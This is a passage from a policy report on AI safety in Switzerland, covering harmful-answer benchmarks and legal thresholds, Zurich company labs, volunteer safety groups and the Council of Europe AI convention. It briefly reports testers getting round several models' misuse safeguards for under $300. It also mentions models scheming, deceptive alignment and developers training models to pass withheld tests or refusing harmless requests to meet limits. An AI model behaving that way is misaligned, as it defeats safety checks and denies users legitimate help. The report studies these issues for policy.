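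A good score is much weaker evidence. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 requests could still have a true rate of harmful answers of about 3%. AgentHarm's tasks are only in English, and its simulated tools make them easier than real crimes. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Such a score measures willingness to help with harm, but applying a rule on extreme risks also requires knowing whether the help would succeed.

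A fixed legal limit would be risky too. If parliament banned models with more than 5% harmful answers, the model in the worked example would be banned because its reported rate is 6.9%, although its true rate is 2%. A developer could also meet the limit by making the model refuse more harmless requests. Before imposing a penalty, an authority should therefore have people check the flagged answers and look at how much ordinary work the model completes.

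The cost of an attack may be a better basis for a standard than a percentage. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that testers could not get around the safeguards against high-risk misuse in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but got around those in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI says that a known defence exists for every type of weakness it found, and has proposed a minimum standard made up of safeguards that developers already use. A law could require these safeguards without claiming that a model that has them is safe.

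Authorities would also have to keep some of the requests secret, or developers could train their models to pass the test. AgentHarm withheld 30% of its tasks for this reason. But a company that faces a fine must be able to challenge the evidence. Parliament could let a court-appointed expert inspect the secret requests and repeat the test on the same version of the model.

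## Whether company laboratories in Zurich strengthen or drain safety research

Any permanent Swiss team that tests AI models will have to recruit people who could also work for Google or Anthropic without leaving Zurich. Supporters of the company laboratories say the laboratories pay for doctorates, share their knowledge with the universities, and keep researchers in the country who would otherwise go to California. Critics reply that the companies hire away the people who should train the next generation, and that researchers who depend on a company's money are less free to criticise it. The dispute is hard to settle because there are no exact figures on how many graduates join big technology companies, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), which cites the newspaper NZZ.

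### Who does research in Zurich

Google has been in Zurich since 2004. Its office there is now its largest engineering centre outside the United States, according to Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*, and its AI subsidiary Google DeepMind also has researchers in the city. Swissinfo's *OpenAI to set up new office in Switzerland* reported that OpenAI announced a Zurich office in December 2024, initially with three researchers.

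Anthropic followed in early 2025 and hired Neil Houlsby from Google DeepMind to lead its Zurich office, as Davies reported in *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office* (2025). Later that year Anthropic called it a "small research-focused office". For comparison, the company employed about 200 people in London in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026), and planned to triple its workforce outside the United States.

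Less is publicly known about the other laboratories. Marc Pollefeys, a computer science professor at ETH Zurich, also directs Microsoft's Mixed Reality and AI Lab. According to the location agency Greater Zurich Area, Apple has hired AI specialists from Google for what the Financial Times called a "secret European lab in Zurich". Meta has expanded in the city, reportedly for AI and research, and Jeff Bezos's venture Prometheus has opened an office there.

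When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their Zurich offices, they emphasised the capabilities of future models. OpenAI's first three researchers there were to work on multimodal models, which combine text with images or sound. Anthropic's office develops large language models and the infrastructure behind them, with a focus on multimodal abilities, according to Greater Zurich Area. Neither company announced a safety or security team for Zurich. Some employees may well do such work, particularly at Anthropic, which describes itself as a safety company. But graduates who join these offices do not necessarily work on safety, so general figures on AI talent are a poor guide to safety research.

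### From Google to OpenAI to Meta

Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai worked together at Google DeepMind in Zurich. They helped develop the Vision Transformer, which processes images with the type of network that language models use for text. The Decoder reported that OpenAI hired all three in December 2024 to set up its Zurich office. About six months later they moved to Meta.

All three researchers came from Google, as did Houlsby, so no Swiss university lost staff through these moves, and at first the new offices mostly competed with Google's older one. Meta also has an office in Zurich, so researchers who dislike one company can move to another without leaving the city. This supports the argument that the laboratories keep people in Switzerland.

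The case also shows the risk to universities of relying on a company's local staff. If an ETH professor had informally arranged access to a model with OpenAI's three founding researchers in Zurich, her contacts would have left by the summer. A contract with the company itself, stating which model she could use and for how long, would have protected her better.

### What the universities gain

Switzerland had more than 110 AI researchers and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025, the highest share in the world, according to the Stanford AI Index, cited by Swissinfo. That is roughly 10,000 people in a country of about nine million. More AI researchers move to Switzerland than leave it. The company offices presumably account for some of this, but the figures cover all of AI, and safety is a small part of it.

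The companies also support research at the universities. Google gave the ETH AI Center 500,000 francs in 2026 and provided three doctoral researchers at ETH Zurich with money and mentors, Netzwoche reports. If a doctoral researcher costs 100,000 francs a year, the donation would pay for five of them for one year. It equals a tenth of the average annual budget of the Swiss National AI Institute. The money is useful, but the centre could probably replace it if Google stopped paying.

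CaMeL, the design that limits what an attacker can make an AI agent do, is better evidence that safety research can benefit from such ties, because researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed it together. But such cooperation doesn't require a laboratory in the same city. While at EPFL in Lausanne, Maksym Andriushchenko developed AgentHarm mainly with people from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute.

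Access to models may be the greatest benefit, if a company offers academics more than the public interface. Even then, they could lose access for reasons outside the company's control. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable system, and the company had to withdraw it without notice, according to Swissinfo. Any Swiss doctoral student whose thesis depended on that model would have had to start again with another. Models with public weights are a safer choice for long projects, even if they are weaker.

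### What the universities lose

Andreas Krause, who heads the ETH AI Center, told the NZZ that a large share of its graduates go to big technology companies. He considers this a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty. Some of these graduates work in the companies' Swiss offices and others in the United States. Companies meet students long before graduation, through internships and mentoring. According to Netzwoche, Google recruits at hackathons and meetings of a student association, GDG on Campus Zurich.

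Most of these graduates normally leave the university, because a professor may train dozens of doctoral students during a career and the university needs only one as a successor. The companies do more damage when they hire experienced postdoctoral researchers, who often supervise doctoral students from day to day. If two of them leave a group of twelve, the professor may have to admit fewer students, and the university will then train fewer specialists for years. Public bodies such as the test institute in Zug would also have fewer specialists to hire.

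Only a few moves by safety researchers are on public record, and they do not follow one pattern. Two of the three people who wrote with Florian Tramèr about the lack of progress in their field worked at Anthropic by 2026. Andriushchenko left Switzerland for a research institute in Germany, where a philanthropic funder supports his group, so not every departure can be blamed on Google or OpenAI. To keep a young researcher like him, a Swiss university would have to offer a group and the money to run it.

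Pay presumably influences many of these decisions, but the companies don't publish what they pay researchers in Zurich. In December 2025 *ETH Zürich*, the newspaper Blick's collection of stories about the university, promoted a podcast in which an insider called Zurich "the cheaper Silicon Valley". A salary that is low by Californian standards can still be far more than a university pays. A fair comparison would cover people with the same experience and include company shares, which can make up much of a researcher's income. It would also account for the temporary nature of many university posts. The universities cannot outbid the companies, but they could offer more permanent positions below the rank of professor and the freedom to publish whatever the researchers find.

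### Company money and the freedom to criticise

A company can influence research without suppressing any study, by paying for the topics it likes. Suppose a professor has money for one more doctoral student, and a company offers to fund a second if he works on making image models faster. The professor remains free to study how the company's agent leaks patient data, but only one of her two new students works on safety, while the other works on speed. Many such offers could change what a department studies without anyone breaking a rule.

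ETH Zurich has rules against donors directly influencing its professorships. Under the terms in the ETH Zurich Foundation's *Geförderte Professuren* (2026), donors can support only professorships that the university already plans to create. The university chooses the professors, who have no legal or other obligations to the donors. The foundation pays the donations to the university's management in annual instalments and reports to the donors on how the funded topics are developing. The terms also protect the freedom to teach, research and publish.

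These terms make it difficult for a donor to choose a compliant professor or block a paper. But donors can choose which of the planned professorships to support, and the university may fill those chairs sooner. Technology companies will probably prefer to fund a chair in robotics over one in the independent auditing of their products. The university could reduce this effect by asking for general donations to computer science and deciding itself how to use them.

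Having a mix of donors also helps, because a centre can then risk offending one of them, provided that no single donor pays for most of its staff. The ETH AI Center, which opened in 2020, has had support from three foundations as well as Google and Meta, according to ETH Zurich Foundation's *Make an impact, shape the future*. EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI* lists Google as an industry member of the Swiss National AI Institute, alongside Swisscom, the bank Julius Baer and the watchmaker Audemars Piguet.

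Joint appointments also raise the question of whether researchers disclose their company ties when they comment on policy. Pollefeys, who works for both ETH Zurich and Microsoft, praised Switzerland's "flexible and pragmatic" approach to regulation in Swissinfo. He may well hold the same view without the second job, and Swissinfo named both roles, so readers could judge for themselves. Members of parliament need the same information. Beobachter revealed that researchers from the two universities had lobbied them by email against Petra Gössi's copyright motion. A line under each researcher's name about company funding would have helped members weigh the advice, though it would not have made the arguments any less valid.

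In January 2012 a journalist asked EPFL for its 2003 research agreement with the food company Nestlé and its register of professors' outside interests. The federal data protection commissioner issued a recommendation on the case more than two years later (EDÖB 2014). The commissioner also handled a parallel case at ETH Zurich, over documents that included a list of externally funded professorships and a partnership agreement with the agricultural company Syngenta (EDÖB 2014). If a request about an AI laboratory took that long today, the model in question would be obsolete before anyone could read the contract. The universities could avoid this delay by publishing the sum, the duration and any restrictions on publication as soon as they sign an agreement.

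Employees of AI companies can still write critical papers. Nicholas Carlini, one of Tramèr's co-authors, worked at Google DeepMind when the first version of their paper on the field's lack of progress appeared. The paper warns that secrecy makes commercial systems harder to test. But criticising a whole field is easier than criticising one's employer, so a paper in which a Zurich researcher exposes a serious flaw in one of her employer's products would be better evidence of independence.

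### Researchers from outside Europe

Some graduates cannot easily stay in Switzerland to work at either a university or a company in Zurich. Many international graduates leave Switzerland because of strict visa rules and a shortage of venture capital for start-ups, according to an article in the investors' magazine Globalance that draws on the ETH security researcher Myriam Dunn Cavelty. EU citizens can stay under the agreement on free movement. The Foreign Nationals and Integration Act gives graduates from most other countries six months after their degree to find work. Their employer doesn't have to look for a Swiss or European candidate first if the job is of high scientific or economic interest.

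A large company can probably make that case more easily than a think tank with five employees. The permit rules may therefore push an Indian or American safety researcher towards a company laboratory even if she would rather work for a non-profit. Parliament could correct this by stating in the law that independent testing of AI systems counts as a scientific interest.

This would be a good time to hire. According to Swissinfo, the Stanford index found that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States fell by 80% within a year. Pollefeys says Switzerland can attract top people from the EU, the United States and the Middle East. The universities and the test institute will benefit only if they have jobs to offer when these people arrive.

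### Counting where graduates go

The NZZ calls the recruitment of Swiss-trained specialists a brain drain, but the term can describe several different losses. Suppose ETH Zurich and EPFL together award 20 doctorates in machine-learning security, and the graduates take the following jobs:

| First employer | Graduates | Living in Switzerland | Working on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 8 | 5 |
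| Universities | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Public bodies and non-profit organisations | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 13 |

In this invented example, 13 of the 20 graduates stay in Switzerland and 13 continue to work on safety, but only five join a Swiss university, public body or non-profit organisation. A company could truthfully say that most graduates stay in the country, and a professor who can't fill a post could also be right that independent Swiss research loses most of them.

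A useful count would record each graduate's employer, country and field of work one year and five years after the doctorate. It would include postdoctoral researchers and people who return from companies to universities, since a few years at Google may make someone a better professor. The Federal Statistical Office already surveys graduates at these two points, so the universities could build on its surveys. Because the field is so small, they would have to combine several years of data to protect individuals' privacy.

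The count should begin with people who graduated before OpenAI and Anthropic came to Zurich. If fewer graduates have left the country since then and the universities still fill their research posts, the offices have probably strengthened the field. If as many leave as before and the universities struggle to find postdoctoral researchers, the offices have probably drained it, as critics argue. Neither result would be conclusive, because American immigration policy changed during the same period and may have kept people in Switzerland anyway. The universities could learn more by asking everyone who turns down a research post which job they took instead, and why.

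## Whether volunteer groups can supply safety researchers

At EPFL and ETH Zurich, students and other volunteers run evening courses, reading groups and weekend competitions to interest potential researchers in AI safety. Most of these volunteer groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many in the movement consider extreme risks from AI one of the most urgent problems.

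Supporters say small sums can produce researchers that the normal curriculum would not. Critics object that the groups bring one movement's priorities into Swiss universities and take credit for people who would have entered the field anyway.

### Which groups are still active

Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) began as a reading group and has organised talks and courses since 2022. In spring 2026 it had seven volunteers and advertised for a paid director. It had secured funding for a full-time post for 14 months from May 2026, at 75,000 francs a year, or 87,500 francs in total. The contract would end just after the Geneva AI Summit. This timing suits the group, because Zurich AI Safety (2025) had already written that it wanted to influence the summit "towards a safety-aligned focus". It also hoped to become a national organisation that would help students elsewhere start groups.

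Safe AI Lausanne is a student association at EPFL and part of EA Lausanne, the local effective altruism group. It started a fortnightly reading group in March 2026, according to its *AI Safety Reading Group* (2026). EA Lausanne and a group called Lausanne AI Alignment have held competitions on the same campus.

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, ran summer fellowships, the main programme in Geneva, until 2023 and then moved them to London under a new name.

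PauseAI, a protest movement, seems to have no Swiss chapter. Longterm Wiki lists 16 national chapters, including those in France, Germany and Italy, but none in Switzerland. PauseAI Global wants companies to stop developing the most powerful AI systems until states agree on binding safety rules. The lack of a Swiss chapter makes little difference to the supply of researchers, since PauseAI recruits campaigners.

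### From a free evening to a research project

Students usually start with an event that requires little commitment. *AI Safety Intro Evening* announced a 90-minute introduction in ETH Zurich's main building. The event page lists 53 attendees, though such counts probably include people who registered but did not come. The organisers used the evening to introduce a six-week course on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

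The *AI Safety Fellowship*, a similar course at EPFL in March and April 2026, had four sessions and 16 participants. Applicants needed a basic knowledge of machine learning but no background in safety. One session covered deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. Another covered scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work they can no longer check unaided. The main text was the AI Safety Atlas, from the French organisation CeSIA.

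Students who want to continue can join a group that reads research papers. At one session of Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group*, attended by 23 people, co-author Alex Lloyd presented a paper by the research organisation Apollo Research on how to stop AI models from scheming. Another session, with 12 participants, covered how language models can pass on behavioural traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. The programme also included Isaia Gisler's ongoing research on the same effect. Such a session may be the first chance for students who have only read papers to see an unfinished project and ask how it began.

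Competitions let students try safety work themselves. Lausanne AI Alignment's *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL* invited students to spend 48 hours looking for failures that occur only when several AI systems interact. Teams with suitable demonstrations could co-author a large report with the Cooperative AI Foundation. At EA Lausanne's *AI Safety Forecasting Hackathon*, each team could get $400 worth of computing time. A weekend is too short to learn research methods, but students who build a working demonstration can show it to a potential supervisor.

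The next step is a full-time fellowship of two or three months, in which a mentor supervises a research project. ZAIS wants its director to refer people to programmes such as MATS in the United States and ERA in Britain. The step after that is a doctorate or a job, where volunteers can offer little help. They can explain what a good doctoral project would look like, but only a professor can offer a place and fund it.

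### The Geneva fellowship and its move to London

CHERI's first summer programme was a small experiment. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a grant report by a funder close to effective altruism, Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva received $34,064 to support up to ten students for six weeks, or about $3,400 each for ten students. Ozzie Gooen, who assessed the application, wasn't sure that Swiss universities had enough promising students who would not get into other summer programmes. He also noted that EA Geneva had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to the movement's long-term concerns, but they typically left Geneva, largely because the organisations they wanted to work for were elsewhere.

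The programme grew quickly. In 2022 it had 21 fellows, chosen from about 80 applicants, and paid each of them 6,000 francs for eight weeks. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $286,500 to the fellowship. For the 2023 programme, CHERI brought the fellows to Geneva for eight weeks and particularly encouraged governance research, because it had close contacts with policy organisations (CHERI, 2023).

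In 2024 the initiative renamed itself Pivotal Research and held the fellowship in London. Pivotal Research (2024) gave Switzerland's comparatively small network as the main reason for the move. Its organisers also concluded that fellowships alone are a poor way to build a new centre, because they last only a few weeks a year and do little to keep people in one place. This is strong evidence against relying on summer programmes to staff Swiss institutions, because the organisers had good reason to hope that their own programme would do so.

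### The Lausanne panel of March 2024

Safe AI Lausanne was better placed to bring students together with established researchers because it could invite people who already worked nearby. Its *Panel* on 5 December 2023, when the association still described itself as recently created, featured the canton of Vaud's delegate for digital affairs, the head of a digital trust initiative at the innovation park, and an EPFL specialist in the ethics and law of AI.

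Three months later the students organised a second discussion, on how to combine safety with innovation in the new Swiss AI Initiative. It took place on Monday 11 March 2024 in an EPFL lecture hall, and EPFL listed it in the university's calendar. Safe AI Lausanne had invited four speakers:

- Carmela Troncoso ran EPFL's laboratory for security and privacy engineering. The Swiss AI Initiative lists her and Florian Tramèr as its leads for language-model security.
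- Sabine Süsstrunk, an EPFL professor of computer vision, was president of the Swiss Science Council, which advises the Federal Council on research policy.
- Václav Volhejn was a machine-learning scientist at Lakera, a Zurich company that protects AI systems against attacks such as prompt injection.
- Konrad Seifert was co-head of the Simon Institute in Geneva.

The discussion was due to last 75 minutes. Afterwards, EPFL's hot chocolate association served free drinks, and Safe AI Lausanne required registration to make sure there were enough. This informal part may have been more useful than the discussion to a student looking for a thesis topic, because they could ask Troncoso which problems her laboratory was working on, or Volhejn what his company needed, without having to write to them first.

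Such an evening costs little, and it put students in a room with one of the two people responsible for security research in the programme that later produced Apertus. But no public record shows that anyone who attended went on to work with a speaker.

### A conference full of recruiters

The Zurich AI Safety Day, on 27 September 2025, was much larger. ZAIS hosted it with BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses. ZAIS received over 350 applications and admitted more than 200 people from across Europe to the ten-hour programme. In its invitation, *Zurich AI Safety Day*, BlueDot Impact promised talks on technical research and governance, and a fair where every organisation, including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, would be hiring or looking for collaborators.

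Most of the employers named in the invitation are British or American, so the conference may have helped some participants leave Switzerland. But ZAIS shares its co-working space in Zurich with Apollo Research, so at least one of these employers seems to have a presence in the city.

*Save the date* (Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann, 2026) reported that participants rated the event 4.6 out of 5 on average and that 80% left with concrete next steps for their careers. It also announced a two-day successor at ETH Zurich on 7 and 8 November 2026, with more than 300 people expected. In *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day*, the organisers quoted a participant who had found out "that AI safety is sexy now". A next step can be anything from a doctoral application to a single email, so a follow-up a year later would have been more informative.

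The universities have begun to organise such meetings too. Two days after the Zurich conference, the EPFL AI Center and the UK AI Security Institute held *Evaluations, Impact, and the Science of AI Safety* (2025), a half-day symposium on testing AI systems where EPFL students could present posters on their work. If such events become routine, students will depend less on volunteers for their first contact with the field.

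### One movement's priorities

The suspicion that the groups bring in one movement's priorities is partly justified. The EPFL course takes its topics from research on extreme risks, and a student could complete its last two weeks without studying cases like the rejected job applicants AlgorithmWatch CH worries about. ZAIS required its future director to have a solid understanding of "the existential risk perspective", the view that AI could threaten humanity's survival. An expert on discrimination who doubted this view would probably not have got the job.

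On the other hand, the courses are voluntary, and concentrating on one type of risk does no harm if students can learn about the others elsewhere. The groups have also invited outsiders. Of the seven people on the two Lausanne panels, only Seifert worked for an organisation focused on long-term risks. Students who attended would have heard at least as much about security, law and public administration as about long-term risks.

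The groups' dependence on a few funders is a more serious problem. The last stage of ZAIS's hiring process was an hour-long call with its main funder, which the job advertisement did not name. Donors to an ETH professorship, by contrast, have no say in who gets the chair. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the Geneva fellowship, helped fund Maksym Andriushchenko's doctorate at EPFL and, under its new name, now supports his group in Tübingen. If such a funder lost interest in Switzerland or changed its mind about which research matters, several steps on the same career path could disappear at once.

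People inside the movement see a related weakness. Adam Gleave, who also assessed applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in 2021 that effective altruism had influenced a large share of the people in AI safety, and that the field was therefore missing a much larger pool of AI researchers. He hoped that academic laboratories would recruit students with no connection to the movement. Troncoso's and Tramèr's groups can recruit such students.

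### Would they have entered the field anyway?

Andriushchenko's career shows that a student group is not a necessary step. His biography at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists a master's degree in Germany, an internship at Adobe and then a doctorate at EPFL that Google helped to fund, but no student group or summer programme. Gisler did research while taking part in a volunteer group, but it is not clear which came first. No publicly documented career seems to lead from a Swiss introductory course through a Swiss fellowship to a doctorate in AI safety.

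Even when someone takes all these steps, the groups may have changed only the timing. Gleave thought that when his fund paid for a doctorate, it had most often helped the person start sooner without changing their eventual career. Talented applicants can usually find other funding. A free reading group reaches people earlier, when they may not yet have chosen a field, but the same doubt applies to students who join because they have already decided to work on safety.

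In 2022 CHERI and similar programmes at Stanford and Cambridge asked their fellows how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job that reduces existential risks. The average answer was about 80% at the start and did not measurably rise by the end. The Swiss fellows began less committed and changed their minds more, in both directions. CHERI had admitted some people who knew little about the subject, hoping to change more careers. That was probably the right choice for a programme meant to make a difference, although a programme that admits only committed students will look more successful a few years later.

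The survey also offers some support for the fellowships. Many fellows said they would otherwise have spent the summer on an unrelated internship, studying or doing research on their own, or doing nothing related to their careers. They also thought they had learned about as much about research as they would have in an academic internship. But only 20 fellows completed all three questionnaires, and the organisers did not survey rejected applicants.

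ERA, the Cambridge programme's successor, later published a list of what some former fellows were doing and warned readers not to treat it as proof of the programme's impact. No evaluation of the Swiss groups seems to have used a comparison group.

A randomised comparison would not be hard to organise. When a course or fellowship has more suitable applicants than places, the organisers could draw lots for the last places and contact everyone in the draw three years later. If 12 of 20 participants were then working on safety, a programme that had cost 300,000 francs might appear to have produced researchers at 25,000 francs each. But if 9 of the 20 who had lost the draw were also working on safety, the programme would have added only about three, at 100,000 francs each. Even that estimate would be uncertain, because so small a difference between two groups of 20 could easily be due to chance.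 The groups in Zurich and Lausanne would therefore have to use the same method and combine their results over several years.

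## How much Switzerland shaped the Council of Europe's AI convention

Switzerland has played its most visible part in international AI policy at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, where Thomas Schneider, deputy director of the Swiss communications office OFCOM, chaired the committee that negotiated the AI convention. The drafts and the participants' accounts suggest that he mainly influenced the pace of the negotiations, while larger powers settled the two hardest disputes. Critics accuse him of steering the treaty towards what the United States wanted, and supporters credit him with getting a treaty at all, but both assume he had more influence than this evidence suggests.

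### From the first committee to the Swiss signature

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the negotiations from documents and seven interviews, most of them with participants. In September 2019 the Council of Europe set up a preparatory committee to find out whether a treaty on AI was feasible. In its December 2020 study, the committee recommended a new binding convention over a declaration or changes to older treaties. Most of the 260 responses to a consultation in spring 2021 supported a binding treaty, but people already disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly. In December 2021 the committee published an outline of what the treaty might contain.

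Schneider became chair of its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in April 2022. By then the governments had largely settled on a binding treaty with general principles. All 46 member states had a vote. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), the organisation's Committee of Ministers also admitted 11 other states as observers, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. The European Commission negotiated for the EU.

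The EU was still working on its AI Act, and European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023. The committee agreed on a text on 14 March 2024, one day before its deadline. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature on 5 September at a ministerial conference in Vilnius. Eunews (2024) reported that the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the ten that signed that day. Switzerland waited until 27 March 2025, after the Federal Council had chosen its approach to AI regulation, and was the fifteenth to sign.

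The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Fifteen member states have signed, none of them an EU country.

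Four more signatories, including three member states, would have to ratify the treaty by the end of February for it to be in force when the Geneva AI Summit opens on 21 June 2027. Switzerland will not be one of them, because it plans to open the consultation on its implementing law only in spring 2027.

### What a state promises by ratifying

A state that ratifies the treaty must put seven principles into practice: human dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. It must also provide remedies that let people whose rights an AI system significantly affects get information about the system and challenge its decisions before a competent authority. People who interact with an AI system must be told that it is one.

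States that ratify the treaty must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems, from design until retirement, pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also have national bodies that supervise compliance. Once the treaty is in force, ratifying states will discuss how they apply it in a Conference of the Parties, where each has an equal voice.

A cantonal hospital that uses an AI agent to sort its email would probably count as a public authority, so the treaty would apply in full. A patient who got a late appointment because she wrote in poor German could ask how the agent had sorted her message and complain to an authority. The treaty offers less to a job applicant rejected by a private insurer, because her protection depends on how Switzerland decides to treat companies.

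The explanatory report stresses that the treaty creates no new human rights. The treaty repeatedly requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose existing law is good enough can leave it unchanged. Measures can also include guidance and other non-binding instruments. This flexibility makes the treaty easier to ratify but will also make violations difficult to prove.

The negotiating committee also produced HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects people's rights, with Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Any state can use it, even one that has not signed the treaty, so a canton could already try it on a hospital's email agent.

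### Whether to cover private companies

Negotiators argued longest about companies that do not work for the state. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported in June of that year that the United States was leading a push to exclude them. Half a year later nothing had been settled, and the Council of Europe's draft of 18 December 2023 contained three options:

- Option A applied the treaty to every AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried it out.
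- Option B applied it to public authorities and "entities acting on their behalf". For other companies, states would take "appropriate steps".
- Option C covered everyone in principle, but allowed states to address the risks from private entities "progressively".

The US delegation said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and the companies working for them. The Biden administration had legal authority over federal agencies and their contractors, but Congress had not yet decided how to regulate other companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed with the US position, arguing that such treaties traditionally protect citizens against the state. In January 2024 these four countries and Israel threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage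 of Private Companies* (2024). The United Kingdom was the only one of the five with a vote.

The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies, as the AI Act does. In an open letter, more than 90 organisations and academics, including AlgorithmWatch CH and Digitale Gesellschaft, asked the negotiators to cover both the public and private sectors. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American think tank that followed the talks, argued that the greatest threat from AI comes from private companies. The case of the rejected applicant illustrates his argument, since both the insurer and the maker of its software are private.

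Swissinfo's *AI regulation* reported that two models remained by early 2024. Under the "opt-out" model, the treaty would bind both the public and private sectors, but a state could exempt its companies for a time, and the parties would review the arrangement after a few years. Under the "opt-in" model, it would bind only the public sector, and governments would merely "seek to ensure" adequate measures for companies. The Swiss delegation favoured opt-in. One insider told Swissinfo that the Americans disliked opt-out because they would have had to exempt their companies openly.

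Under the compromise in Article 3 of the Council of Europe's treaty text (2024), each state "shall address risks and impacts" from private actors that do not work for the authorities. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It can change this declaration at any time.

Hoxtell counts the result as a victory for the opt-in side. The victory is qualified, because "shall address" is firmer than "seek to ensure" and the Commission secured the compulsory declaration. A government that ratifies the treaty cannot ignore companies, but it can comply while doing rather little about them, since the explanatory report allows industry agreements as a possible measure. Switzerland could argue that OFCOM's guide to codes of conduct already contributes to its compliance.

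In April 2024, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, unanimously called the treaty's separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". It urged all member states to apply the treaty to companies in full. Norway promised to do so when it signed, and the EU says it will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. Switzerland signed without a declaration, so it must choose between these options when it ratifies. A country outside the EU can accept full coverage, as Norway did, but the choice was easier for Norway because it adopts much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area.

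### The exemption for national security

The United States wanted the treaty to be stricter on national security than the EU did. A civil society representative told Hoxtell that American officials expected authoritarian states to use a national security exemption to join without giving up surveillance that violates human rights. The officials reasoned that if the treaty covered security agencies, a government such as China's would have to accept limits on them or stay out. This account is more credible coming from civil society than it would be from a US official alone.

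The EU could not agree to include national security in the treaty because its member states had given the Commission no mandate to do so. They had also insisted on keeping military, defence and national security uses out of the AI Act. An open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* shows that civil society groups opposed a broad exemption. The Americans eventually gave way.

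The December 2023 draft also offered several versions of the national security provision. Option A exempted activities that protect "essential national security interests" if they complied with international law and respected democratic institutions. Option B let each state take the measures "that it determines are necessary", within its obligations under international law. Option C applied the treaty to security agencies but let states restrict it where necessary.

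The adopted text is closest to Option A but looser. A state need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", without the word "essential" that Option A had included. Option A exempted these activities "if" they complied with international law, but the final text replaces that condition with an "understanding" that they do. An intelligence service that used AI to spy on journalists illegally would have lost the exemption under Option A. It is less clear that it would lose it under the final text, although it would still be violating human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence.

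Hoxtell regards the reference to human rights law as a success for civil society. That is fair compared with no reference, but the December wording would have been better for the NGOs. The outcome also weakens the accusation that Schneider gave the United States whatever it wanted, since it lost one of the two main disputes.

### The closed drafting group

Civil society groups had attended all the meetings of the preparatory committee. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, a Verfassungsblog commentary by some of the participants, protested when the new committee moved the drafting to a group for governments only. The 68 observers from civil society and industry could still speak at plenary meetings and comment on drafts. But they could not see how governments reached a compromise, and they could not discuss the group's papers with their own members because the papers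 were confidential.

They also had little time. Before the last meeting in March 2024, CAIDP complained in *The CoE Convention on AI* that they would have less than 24 hours to read the revised treaty. CAIDP also noted that the Council of Europe had allowed more participation when it updated its data protection convention.

Accounts of who wanted the closed group differ slightly. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* blames the United States. According to Hoxtell, the Commission at first favoured open drafting but gave in when some EU countries joined the British and Americans in asking for confidentiality. Officials said that leaks had complicated the talks and that a smaller group would work faster. Neither account says Schneider initiated the closed group, but he defended it. He told Swissinfo that the delegates needed "an environment they feel comfortable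 in" to find a compromise and convince their governments that they had given everything.

This is a reasonable defence of private bargaining, since a diplomat may find a public concession hard to explain at home, but it doesn't justify giving people one day to read the result. The committee did publish drafts in February, July and December 2023, so outsiders could follow the main choices until shortly before the end.

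The NGOs still influenced the treaty despite their exclusion from the closed group. Hoxtell credits them with the treaty's duty to assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with language on the environment in the explanatory report. The rule also excluded companies, but they had less reason to object. Their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft because they expected few new duties from the treaty.

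### What another chair might have changed

A chair can decide who speaks next, propose a compromise and choose how much of a meeting to spend on it. Schneider told Swissinfo that he acted as a moderator and would rather include one proposal too many in a draft than leave one out. The December 2023 draft, which contained competing options and hundreds of words in square brackets, fits this description.

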